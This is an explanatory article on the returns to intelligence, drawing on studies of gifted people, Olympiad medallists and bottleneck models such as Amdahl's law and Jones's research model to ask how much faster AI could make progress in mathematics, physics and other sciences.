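# Does more intelligence bring proportionally more progress? Returns to intelligence in mathematics, physics and other sciences, and what they imply for AI

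## What does it mean to say that intelligence has diminishing returns?

The returns to intelligence are the gains from applying more intelligence to a task. Intelligence here means a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and invention. Economists have long asked how much a farm gains from another labourer or another acre. The similar question about intelligence is newer, and it became pressing because developers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect to build systems that outperform the most capable people. Such systems could change medicine and technology within years if a little more intelligence brings a lot more scientific progress, but they would change much less if the gains soon shrink, however intelligent they became.

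By late 2026 AI had settled several famous problems in mathematics. One model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about which polynomial maps have inverses. Medicine and the wider economy changed far less. New drugs still needed years of clinical trials, and the economics blog Noahpinion found little disruption to employment and, at best, respectable productivity growth. There were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years earlier, though many people had expected AI to replace them well before it affected mathematicians.

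Noahpinion reports two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo attributes the slow change to bottlenecks, such as governance, that a machine cannot remove just by being intelligent. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI ability, suspects that intelligence itself has an upper bound. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which can't go much further once the ball is very round, whereas others imagine making a tower taller. People call both explanations "diminishing returns", though either could be true without the other.

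### Diminishing returns and ceilings

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra progress a task or field gains from a small increase in the intelligence applied to it, while all other inputs stay fixed. Returns diminish when each equal step in intelligence adds less progress than the one before. A ceiling is a level of progress that no amount of extra intelligence can exceed while the other inputs stay fixed. The table shows three imaginary fields, each of which gets 60 units of progress from its first unit of intelligence.

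| Units of intelligence | Progress, proportional returns | Progress, diminishing returns without a ceiling | Progress, diminishing returns with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 180 | 110 | 105 |
| 4 | 240 | 125 | 112.5 |
| 10 | 600 | 176 | 119.9 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 311 | just under 120 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 449 | just under 120 |

In the field without a ceiling, the second unit of intelligence adds 30 units of progress, the third adds 20, and the nth adds 60/n. Returns diminish at every step, but each doubling of intelligence still adds at least 30 units of progress, so with enough doublings progress passes any given level. In the field with a ceiling, each unit of intelligence adds half as much progress as the one before, and the total never reaches 120.

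An observer who knew only the first two rows could not tell these two fields apart. This is a problem for arguments based on human beings, since people may span only a small part of the possible range of intelligence. A contributor to the online discussion *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* adds that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so steady returns among people would be weak evidence about returns far above the human level. In terms of the table, Chollet claims that the lower rows do not exist, because the input itself stops growing, whatever the output might have done.

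### Amodei's five limiting factors

The definition of marginal return depends on what counts as "other inputs", and in the debate about AI the usual list of them comes from one essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). In it, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed that people should talk about "the marginal returns to intelligence" as economists talk about the marginal returns to labour or land. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once the planes run out, hiring more pilots does little good. In the case of AI, the pilots are very intelligent machines, and the planes are the other inputs they need.

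Amodei offers five answers and calls the list a guess. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might have much the same problem. The third is that some systems are inherently too complex to predict well. In a chaotic system, small errors compound so fast that an enormous increase in computing power lengthens the forecast only slightly. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include laws, clinical trial rules, the behaviour of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced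 fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is physical laws, which include the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei therefore rejects two extreme views, that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and that it would add very little. He argues that the other factors severely limit what intelligence can achieve in the short run, but that in the long run intelligence "increasingly routes around" all of them except physical laws. For example, researchers might invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, build the larger accelerator, or improve clinical trials so that they take less time.

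The distinction matters because a marginal return holds the other inputs constant, while Amodei's long-run claim lets intelligence change them. Pilots don't build planes, but a sufficiently capable AI would be an engineer as well as a pilot. Intelligence can therefore have steeply diminishing returns over five years and large returns over thirty, so showing the first doesn't refute the second. Amodei calls the speed and order of events the key question, but he doesn't measure how long it takes to work around the constraints. His answers are informed guesses, and he has a commercial interest in them as the head of a company that sells AI.

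The economist Benjamin Jones has since given the phrase a formal meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he treats machine intelligence as productivity at research tasks. He finds that in the short run a 1% rise in that productivity speeds up progress by at most 1%, and that each further 1% rise has a smaller effect as the machines improve at a fixed set of tasks.

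### Smarter, more and faster minds

"More intelligence" can mean smarter minds, more minds or faster minds. A smarter mind solves problems that a less able one would not solve in any reasonable time. More minds can divide a job or try many approaches at once. A faster mind reaches the same answer sooner. Amodei's picture of powerful AI combines all three. He describes a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

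These inputs have separate returns. When each step of a proof depends on the previous one, faster workers help, but adding more workers hardly does. When workers search a million chemical compounds and can examine each one independently, progress rises almost in proportion to the number of workers. Neither task requires greater intelligence, though some problems require only that. Philosophers' thought experiments about a single superhuman genius are therefore a poor way to forecast what a data centre can do.

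Speed is also not the same as intelligence in the ordinary sense. Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI, that a company can roughly halve a model's response time by running it on more hardware, which doesn't make the model any smarter. But extreme differences in speed do matter, because a mediocre answer within a second is generally more useful than a good one after a year.

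Evidence about one of these inputs does not necessarily apply to the others. Noahpinion argues that even if Chollet is right and human minds are already close to the best possible, a society can build more data centres more easily than it can raise its birth rate. Growth would then come from having more minds, much as it came from machinery in the industrial revolution. Strictly, the marginal return to intelligence refers only to the gain from smarter minds.

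### Problems, progress, value and power

The output must be defined as carefully as the input, because it also comes in different kinds. AI can solve individual problems. It can advance a field, meaning that researchers become better able to understand their subject or act on it. It can create economic value. It can also give whoever controls it power, which is the ability to bring about outcomes despite obstacles or opposition.

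A large gain in one of these may bring a small gain in another. According to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while the pace of progress stayed constant or even slowed. Papers are not the same as solved problems, but a count of results can also rise sharply without the field advancing any faster.

Software shows a similar gap between skill and economic value. The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. As Lewis notes, horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026, yet in METR's studies of working programmers, the effect of AI tools on productivity was between a 20% loss and a 20% gain. But programmers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, so either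 the studies or the horizons are an incomplete measure.

Value can also rise faster than ability. Lewis gives the example of football, where the best players earn many times what the rest do because the sport is a tournament and the winners take most of the prizes. Yet Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times as hard. Contests for power may work in the same way. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives the outsized rewards for small advantages in intelligence as one reason to doubt that steep computing requirements will keep AI weak. The argument is strongest where there is a rival to beat, but much of science has no such rival, and being slightly cleverer than a colleague does not by itself enable a biologist to cure a tumour.

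### Intelligence has no natural unit

Diminishing returns, as defined above, require equal steps in intelligence, and nobody knows how to measure those. We can measure length in equal units by laying copies of a rod end to end and counting them. Psychologists can rarely do this with mental abilities, as *The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (2023) explains, so their tests usually only rank people. Stretching the scores unevenly preserves the ranking as long as higher scores stay higher, but it changes the relative size of the steps between them. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) calls the result a "rubber scale", a ruler whose unit changes along its length.

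IQ testers rank people by their test scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 therefore equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. An AI model's benchmark score, the percentage of questions it answers correctly, similarly depends on which questions the test's designers chose.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, seem more reliable because a 400-point lead always means 10-to-1 odds of winning. But we can record the same wins as ratings or as odds, and that choice can reverse our conclusion about returns. Suppose three AI systems play one another at a game of skill, and each then works for a year in the same laboratory.

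| System | Elo rating | Strength, as winning odds against system A | Problems solved in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1,400 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 1,800 | 100 | 40 |

The same results from the same systems show increasing returns on the Elo axis, where the first 400 points add 10 problems and the next 400 add 20. They show steeply diminishing returns on the odds axis, where the first 9 units of strength add 10 problems (about 1.1 each) and the next 90 add 20 (about 0.2 each).

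Real measurements of AI behave like this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, has risen roughly linearly, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical scales. On METR's own tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Taking the minutes at face value leads to the odd conclusion that a single update, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes), brought more progress than all AI development before it.

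Even whether AI progress has sped up is open to this kind of dispute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lewis replies that test designers introduced harder reasoning tests around the time those models arrived, which could have distorted the measurements, but admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

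Computing power does have a natural unit, the arithmetic operation. But computing power is an input to an AI system, so measuring it helps answer a different question, which is how much ability a developer gets from more computing. Those returns are poor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes OpenAI results in which halving a language model's prediction error took about a million times as much computing. This looks like steady progress on the usual graphs, which show a straight line because each equal step along the computing axis multiplies the computing by ten. The essay also points out that financial returns may grow much faster than accuracy, so the spending could still pay off. As Gwern notes in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, people discussing AI scaling often use "diminishing returns" to mean only that a new model has fallen short of the known trend.

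Intelligence may also not be one-dimensional. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it is not, because AI combines superhuman skill in some domains with subhuman skill in others. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models across 39 benchmarks. Both can be right, because a scale that ranks AI models well against one another may still be a poor guide to how they compare with people.

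Some conclusions hold whatever scale we use for intelligence. If a more able system solves more problems, it does so whatever numbers we assign to its ability. A ceiling on output also stays where it is, so relabelling the units of intelligence in the first table cannot raise the last column above 120. Comparisons between fields hold too, if they concern the same step in ability. If replacing one AI model with its successor doubles the rate of new proofs and leaves the rate of new medicines unchanged, then that step brought more progress in mathematics than in medicine, however large the step was. For other conclusions, Lewis recommends arguing in concrete quantities, and considers money the least bad of them.

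Human data have the same ambiguity. Lewis points out that when some achievement rises faster than IQ, two explanations fit equally well. Intelligence may bring accelerating returns, or the returns may be steady and an IQ point near the top of the scale may represent a larger step in intelligence than a point near the middle.

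## Do the most able people achieve proportionally more?

Psychologists and economists have followed very able people for decades, and their data are the closest thing we have to a measurement of the returns to intelligence. The main dispute is whether there is a threshold. Some people think a scientist needs to be fairly intelligent, but that above some level other qualities decide who succeeds. Others think more ability helps at every level.

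### The top 1% and the top 0.01%

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He and his successors have followed more than 5,000 people, most of whom they identified at age 12 or 13. Nearly all such children score close to the maximum on ordinary school tests, so Stanley measured the differences between them with the SAT, a US college entrance exam meant for pupils four or five years older. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%.

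Some of the differences appeared long before the children had careers. Those who scored at least 500 on either half of the SAT, about 1 in 200 of their age group, could learn a full high school course in three weeks at a summer school. Those who scored at least 700, about 1 in 10,000, could learn at least twice as much in that time. Learning speed has real units, so "twice" is meaningful here, unlike with test scores. But the pupils were learning what others had already discovered, and learning is easier to speed up than discovery.

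The adult outcomes in the table come mainly from three follow-ups: *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006), *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014), and *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021).

| Outcome | US adults | Top 1% in childhood | Top 0.01% in childhood |
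|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including law and medicine | about 1% | 28% of men, 24% of women | 52% of men, 54% of women |
| Tenure at a major research university | well under 1% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| At least one patent | about 1% | 4.8% in the lowest-scoring quarter, 13.2% in the highest | 15% |

Success rises with ability in every row, with no sign of a threshold, but the gains are small compared with how rare the ability is. People in the top 0.01% are a hundred times rarer than people in the top 1%, yet only about twice as likely to earn a doctorate or to get tenure at a research university. The cutoffs correspond to IQs of about 135 for the top 1% and 156 for the top 0.01%, so the rates doubled over roughly 21 IQ points. The true gap in tenure may be wider, because the top 0.01% were about 38 when they were counted and the others were around 50.

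The patent figures seem to level off near the top, but this may be misleading. Some of the top 0.01% qualified through their verbal scores. Among those who qualified in mathematics, 19% had a patent by their mid-thirties. The figures also count people with at least one patent, regardless of how many each person has, and one member of a similar group at Duke University had 43.

Lubinski and Benbow blame badly designed studies for the belief that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. To see differences within the top 1%, researchers need a hard enough test, a large sample, data on rare achievements and decades of follow-up. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (2005), Wai, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,975 people in the top 1% from age 13 to 33. Those in the top quarter of the group earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics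 and science, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities than those in the bottom quarter.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, studied 1,586 people in the top 1% of ability. Among those with the same level of degree, people with higher SAT scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This makes it less plausible that high scorers did better simply because they got into better universities and profited from the degrees. However, able children may also have had richer parents or better teachers, and the study's founders offered them special courses.

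Factors other than ability also counted. Lubinski and colleagues compared 380 people from the top 0.01% of ability with 586 graduate students at the best US departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, similar shares of both groups held posts at top-50 universities, but 27% of the former graduate students had patents, compared with 14.5% of the top 0.01%. The graduate students had already chosen careers in which people file patents. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010) reports that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, and the balance between mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts the field they achieve it in.

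### Mathematics contests and later research

The International Mathematical Olympiad provides a closer link between problem-solving and research. Contestants, who are still at school, attempt six problems for up to 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who competed for the last time between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point went with:

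- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations
- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour for leading researchers
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

The last two gains are large relative to how rare the achievements are. About 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and one more point raised the typical chance of doing so by about a twentieth. Only 0.9% spoke at the Congress and about 0.2% won a Fields Medal, and one more point raised those chances by more than a tenth. So ability seems to matter most for the rarest achievements. Olympiad gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as other people with doctorates from the ten best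 departments, though this figure depends on a handful of winners.

A fixed percentage gain per point also compounds. If the pattern holds along the whole scale, ten extra points would be associated with about 30% more publications and 54% more citations, and each point would add more papers than the one before. Returns would therefore be increasing, at least when we measure ability in Olympiad points. But most contestants never became mathematicians, so much of the gain probably reflects who entered the field rather than how much better the strongest were within it.

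The medals might have caused some of the later success by giving winners more opportunities. In their *Online Appendix* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one. They found no clear difference in later careers, though the estimates were imprecise. They also found that points on the two hardest problems of each contest predicted later success more strongly than points on the easier four, as we would expect if the scores measured real ability.

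In the same data, contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. By the study's estimates, a contestant would need about 12 more points to make up that difference, which is slightly more than the standard deviation of the scores. The gap may be due to poorer universities, better-paid careers elsewhere or more intensive training for the contest. If poorer universities are the cause, a change in working conditions can affect research output as much as a large difference in talent.

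### Differences between fields

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the comparison to the Olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. They matched the medallists with winners of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023, and used undergraduates from ten leading universities as a baseline. Mathematics bronze medallists won prizes at about 9 times the baseline rate, silver medallists at 24 times and gold medallists at 70 times. One gold medallist in 56 won a major prize. Informatics medals also predicted prizes, physics medals predicted them only weakly, and chemistry and biology medals did not predict them.

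Among the top 100 scorers in each contest in 2000, 66% of the chemists and 65% of the mathematicians earned a doctorate, but only 48% of the biologists did, so the chemists had not simply left science. One explanation is that success in laboratory science depends more on equipment, money and luck, so extra intelligence helps less there. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because mathematics medallists also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than the physics or informatics medallists won in all fields combined. They suggest that mathematics problems may be a better test of general problem-solving, or that the mathematics contests draw on a larger pool of talent.

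Their objection is reasonable but not decisive, since a prize outside mathematics can still reward theoretical work. Biologists may also win their prizes later in life, and the biology Olympiad only began in 1990. The data are consistent with extra intelligence helping more in mathematics than in biology, but also with the biology contest being a worse test.

### Terman's children and Sweden's top earners

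The best-known evidence for a threshold is much older. Around 1920 the psychologist Lewis Terman began to follow 1,528 children with very high IQs. In 1947 he and Melita Oden reviewed their progress and found that the most and least successful men had had similar IQs as children. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) cite that review as evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. They expect the returns to machine intelligence to level off too.

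Terman's sample is a poor test of this claim. His subjects grew up in homes about one standard deviation above average in socioeconomic status, as *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023) notes. He also wrote letters of recommendation for many of them, which compromised his data on their later achievements, according to the Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving*. These flaws make the group look more successful than its ability alone would have made it. The narrow range of scores may explain why IQ mattered so little within the group, but these flaws don't.

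Among Terman's subjects, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. Among people of similar ability whom Stanley's team found in the 1970s, 28% of the men and 24% of the women did. The share of very able women with doctorates rose sixfold within two generations, and a change in opportunities is a far more likely cause than a change in intelligence.

Newer evidence for levelling off comes from Sweden, where Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) compared men's earnings with their scores on the army's cognitive tests. Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but above a certain income the average score stopped rising, and it was slightly lower among the very highest earners.

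This result is compatible with extra ability continuing to raise pay, because Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able the top earners were, not how much the most able people earned. Suppose that every IQ point adds 1% to a person's pay, and that one person in a thousand, chosen at random, also has a stroke of luck that multiplies it by 20. The very highest earners would then be almost entirely the lucky people, whose average IQ is 100, and the people just below them would be cleverer, even though every IQ point still adds 1%. The American data group people by ability instead, and in them 10.5% of the most able quarter of the top 1% by ability reached the top 5% of incomes, compared with 4.8% of the least able quarter.

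Luck has a similar role in science. Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their publications. In their model, a paper's impact is luck, which varies from paper to paper, multiplied by Q, a factor that stays constant throughout a scientist's career. With the same luck, a scientist with twice the Q gets twice the citations, so a few people produce a large share of the most influential work. Sinatra and colleagues calculated Q from the citations themselves, so we can't use the model to work out how much of Q is intelligence, or whether returns to ability are proportional.

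### Gaining and losing brilliant colleagues

A brilliant mathematician may add more or less to a field than their own papers contribute. The field gains more if the mathematician improves the work of students and colleagues, and less if somebody nearly as good would otherwise have filled the same post. Economists have studied these effects through two historical events in which able scientists moved for political reasons.

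From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics. Some German departments lost their best scientists while others lost nobody. Fabian Waldinger (2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics had worse careers if their departments had lost eminent professors. But in a second study (2011), he found no evidence that the remaining professors of physics, chemistry and mathematics became less productive after losing distinguished departmental colleagues. Very able people seem to have benefited their students more than their colleagues.

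The United States gained many talented mathematicians in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive, and some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but they found no sign that the total output of American mathematics grew much. Agarwal and Gaule explain that newcomers displace other researchers when graduate places and university jobs are limited.

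Extra talent may still have improved the mathematics being published. Borjas and Doran measured papers and citations, and journals print a limited number of papers whoever writes them. Agarwal and Gaule argue that having the most talented people in research is still highly desirable for advancing knowledge, even if they push others out.

These studies are too few to compare fields with confidence. Waldinger's second study found the same lack of effect in all three sciences. But in the life sciences, Azoulay and colleagues (2010) found that researchers published less after an eminent collaborator died. Life scientists may depend more on one another, or losing a collaborator may matter more than losing a colleague who only works in the same department.

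An AI system does not need a professorship, so it would not crowd people out the way Soviet mathematicians did. But it would still compete for laboratory space and readers' attention, which may be just as scarce.

### Beyond the human range

All these data cover only the narrow range of human ability so, like the first rows of the table of imaginary fields, they cannot show whether there is a ceiling just above that range. The researchers' choice of outcome can also determine the shape of the curve. If each Olympiad point always added 1 percentage point to the chance of a doctorate, a contestant with 100 points would have a chance above 100%. The curve therefore has to flatten at some point, even if mathematical ability never stops being useful.

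Test scores only rank people, so an AI system that outscored every human contestant would come first whether it was slightly or far better. The Olympiad scores are also capped at 42 points.

Selection can hide the effect of ability. If a university admits anyone whose marks for talent and diligence add up to at least 10, many of the students with 9 for talent will have little diligence, while those with 4 must have at least 6 for diligence. If the two groups do equally good research, an observer who sees only the students will conclude that talent makes no difference. Studies of working scientists are therefore likely to understate the returns to ability. Stanley's approach avoids much of this problem because he chose people as children, before any university had selected them.

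Competition biases the results in the opposite direction, by exaggerating the advantage of the most able. Mathematicians can win at most four Fields Medals every four years. If every mathematician became twice as able, mathematics would presumably advance faster, but the number of medals would stay the same. A gold medallist's 70-fold advantage in winning prizes therefore does not mean that gold medallists produce 70 times as much knowledge. Tenured posts, and to some extent citations, are limited in the same way. Kording and Marinescu also point out that research yields less progress per researcher than it used to, but that is mainly evidence about the effect of adding researchers, rather than of making them more intelligent.

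These biases don't cancel out, so we can't use the human data to calculate a rate of return for machines. But the data do support the modest prediction that an AI somewhat better than the best mathematicians should achieve more than they do. Achievement was still rising at the top of the human range, and there is no particular reason for it to stop rising exactly where human ability ends, since that limit depends on our biology and not on the difficulty of science. The case is strongest in mathematics. The prediction becomes weaker the further an AI's ability is beyond the human range, and we can't tell from studies of gifted people whether a system far more intelligent than any person would bring enormous gains or almost none.

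## How can bottlenecks cap what intelligence achieves?

Some economists assume a given amount of intelligence, even an infinite amount, rather than extrapolating from gifted people, and ask what else the work requires. Some of the other requirements are bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks that slow the whole process however fast the rest becomes. They can limit a field's progress even if its machines are infinitely intelligent.

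### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time spent on that part. Suppose a computer calculates for 30 minutes and a person then studies the results for 60. An infinitely fast computer would cut the total from 90 minutes to 60, making the whole job 1.5 times as fast. In general, if the improved part used to take a fraction p of the time and now runs k times as fast, the whole job runs 1/(1 − p + p/k) times as fast. This never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large k becomes.

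Amdahl's law combines speeds using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. A driver who covers half of a route at 30 km/h and half at 90 km/h averages 45 km/h, rather than the ordinary average of 60, because the slow half takes three times as long. Even if the car could cover the second half instantly, it would average only 60 km/h over the whole route, twice its speed on the slow half.

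### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones applies the same idea to research. In his model, progress in a field depends on many tasks, such as choosing a question, building an apparatus, collecting data and checking the result. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would.

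The effect of AI then depends on the automation share (the fraction of the field's tasks that machines perform), how productive the machines are at those tasks, and a number, theta (θ), that sets how strongly weak tasks hold back strong ones. If r is the output of each task, progress is proportional to the average of r^θ across tasks, raised to the power 1/θ. With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as θ falls towards minus infinity, progress depends only on the task with the lowest output. Jones assumes that θ is below zero.

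Now suppose that θ = −1 and that machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share in statistics from America and other rich countries. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, those tasks no longer slow research, and by Amdahl's law progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also saves the third of its budget that it used to spend on machines. It can use the money to hire more people, who get through 1.5 times as much of every remaining task. Altogether, progress becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

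The same reasoning works for other values of θ. Let c be the cost of one unit of output at a task, and let b = θ/(θ − 1). If the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, its spending on each task is proportional to c^b, and its rate of progress is proportional to the sum of c^b over all tasks, raised to the power −1/b. Machine tasks therefore make up the same fraction of the sum as they do of spending, s. When they become free, only 1 − s of the sum is left, so progress speeds up by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/b). With θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2, which is why the factor of 1.5 appears twice.

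Most of this gain comes early. Machines 10 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and machines 100 times as productive by a factor of 2.0, so further improvement adds little before the limit of 2.25. That limit applies only if AI does all the machine tasks, and some of them depend on equipment that a smarter AI model does not improve, such as the size of an existing telescope. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence removes a sixth of the sum instead of a third, and the limit falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

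### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

The calculation so far only makes machines better at tasks they already do, but AI can also take over tasks from people. Let ρ be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. If the machines are infinitely capable, only these tasks still add to the sum. They make up (2/3) × ρ of the original sum, so progress is multiplied by ((2/3) × ρ)^(−2).

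The table applies Jones's formula to two imaginary fields. In both, machines initially do half of the tasks for a third of the budget. AI then takes over 25% of the human tasks in one field and 95% in the other.

| Rise in machine productivity | Speed of progress, 25% of human tasks taken over | Speed of progress, 95% of human tasks taken over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 18 times |
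| 100 times | 3.4 times | 103 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 times | 630 times |
| Infinite | 4 times | 900 times |

Once machines are 100 times as productive, all further improvement raises the rate of progress by less than a fifth in the narrowly automated field, but multiplies it by nearly nine in the broadly automated one. So making machines better at their tasks still helps, but how much it helps depends on the share of tasks they can do. If AI took over half of the 5% of tasks still left to people, the limit on the rate of progress would rise from 900 to 3,600, which no improvement at the other tasks could achieve.

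Jones also asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, roughly the change in growth that the industrial revolution brought. With θ = −1, AI must take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is. If it does 80% of them, machines need to be only about 10 times as productive as today's. Amodei's data centre full of geniuses would therefore fall short of a tenfold speedup in any field where people still had to do most of their present tasks themselves.

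The two percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for whole fields. Jones expects pure mathematics and software design to resemble the broadly automated field, because nearly all the work is thinking, and expects drug development and particle physics to gain far less, because so much of the work is experiment. The formula gives another reason to expect a gap, because the limit of 900 assumes that every machine becomes perfect, including the instruments. If half of the machine spending goes on equipment that AI doesn't improve, the limit falls from 900 to 25 in the broadly automated field and from 4 to 2.25 in the other. Mathematicians use little equipment of this kind, so it would lower their limit less than it would for physicists.

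All these figures describe the initial jump in speed, with the state of knowledge held fixed. If discoveries become harder as a field uses up the easier ones, the lasting gain will be smaller. Jones thinks this has happened both in economic growth and in the improvement of computer chips.

### Is theta really about −1?

The limits are very sensitive to θ. If θ were −1/2 instead of −1, the last row of the table would be 8 and 27,000. If θ were zero or higher, there would be no limit, because high enough ability at some tasks would make up for any weakness at the others.

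*Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, provides the main estimate. It compares the citations received by teams' papers and patents with the citation records of the team members, across hundreds of fields. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. At θ = −1, if one scientist's papers typically receive 10 citations and another's receive 90, the two together would do about as well as a pair who typically receive 18 each, although the average of 10 and 90 is 50.

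This evidence is about co-authors, but the model is about tasks. A weak co-author may drag a paper down by doing part of the work badly, as in the model. But eminent scientists may also save their best ideas for eminent collaborators, in which case the poor result reflects the choice of project. Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people and not the machines, but argues that the same principles apply. He proposes a better test, in which experimenters would vary the effort put into each research task and measure the effect on the result.

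Computers have made one part of economic research much faster, but other bottlenecks have still limited progress. Economists constantly use regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with others. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, says that a regression on a million observations would take a lifetime by hand and takes a few seconds on a computer. Regression is a large part of what economists do, so if θ were above zero, their understanding of the economy should have exploded. It didn't, because they still lacked the right concepts, the right data or a convincing way to separate cause from coincidence.

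He admits that nobody knows how to measure progress in economics, which weakens the argument. Economists may also have answered the easier questions first, so that computers prevented a slowdown instead of causing a boom. Still, only an extraordinary slowdown could hide an improvement this large, so θ is unlikely to be well above zero in economics. It's much harder to tell −1 from −1/2 this way, and choosing between them makes the difference between 900 and 27,000.

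Another clue is how much damage a single mistake does. A student who answers 98% of exam questions correctly gets an excellent grade because examiners add up the marks, but a rocket with 98% of its parts working may explode. Where one failure can ruin the whole project, θ is zero or less, and an AI model's average test score is a poor guide to how much it will speed up the work.

### Money, time and the list of tasks

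The model starts from the machine share of spending because accountants record it, but very different fields can have the same share. With θ = −1, machines would account for a third of spending if they did 40% of the tasks at a little over half the cost of people, or if they did 90% of the tasks at less than a three-hundredth of the cost. If machines of the existing quality then took over the remaining tasks, progress would become 1.4 times as fast in the first field and 7.3 times as fast in the second. Also, much of the spending that statisticians classify as non-labour goes on buildings and materials, which AI can't replace. A researcher therefore has to look at the tasks as well as the budget.

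Developers' tests can help show how much research work AI can do. One of them, PaperBench, breaks the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. When Jones wrote in September 2025, the best AI system could do 21% of the work. Such figures go out of date within months, and machine learning is unusually easy to automate because most of its experiments run on computers.

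A more serious problem is that budgets measure money, while many bottlenecks are a matter of time. In the model, a laboratory can speed up any remaining human task by spending more on it. This is reasonable for tasks that more staff can share, but a patient takes as long to recover however many doctors are watching, and waiting may cost very little. In the broadly automated field, the tasks left to people account for a thirtieth of the original budget. Removing the other tasks speeds up progress by a factor of 30, and moving the saved money to the remaining tasks speeds it up by another factor of 30. If money can't speed up the remaining tasks, the limit is 30 instead of 900. For the narrowly automated field, it is 2 instead of 4.

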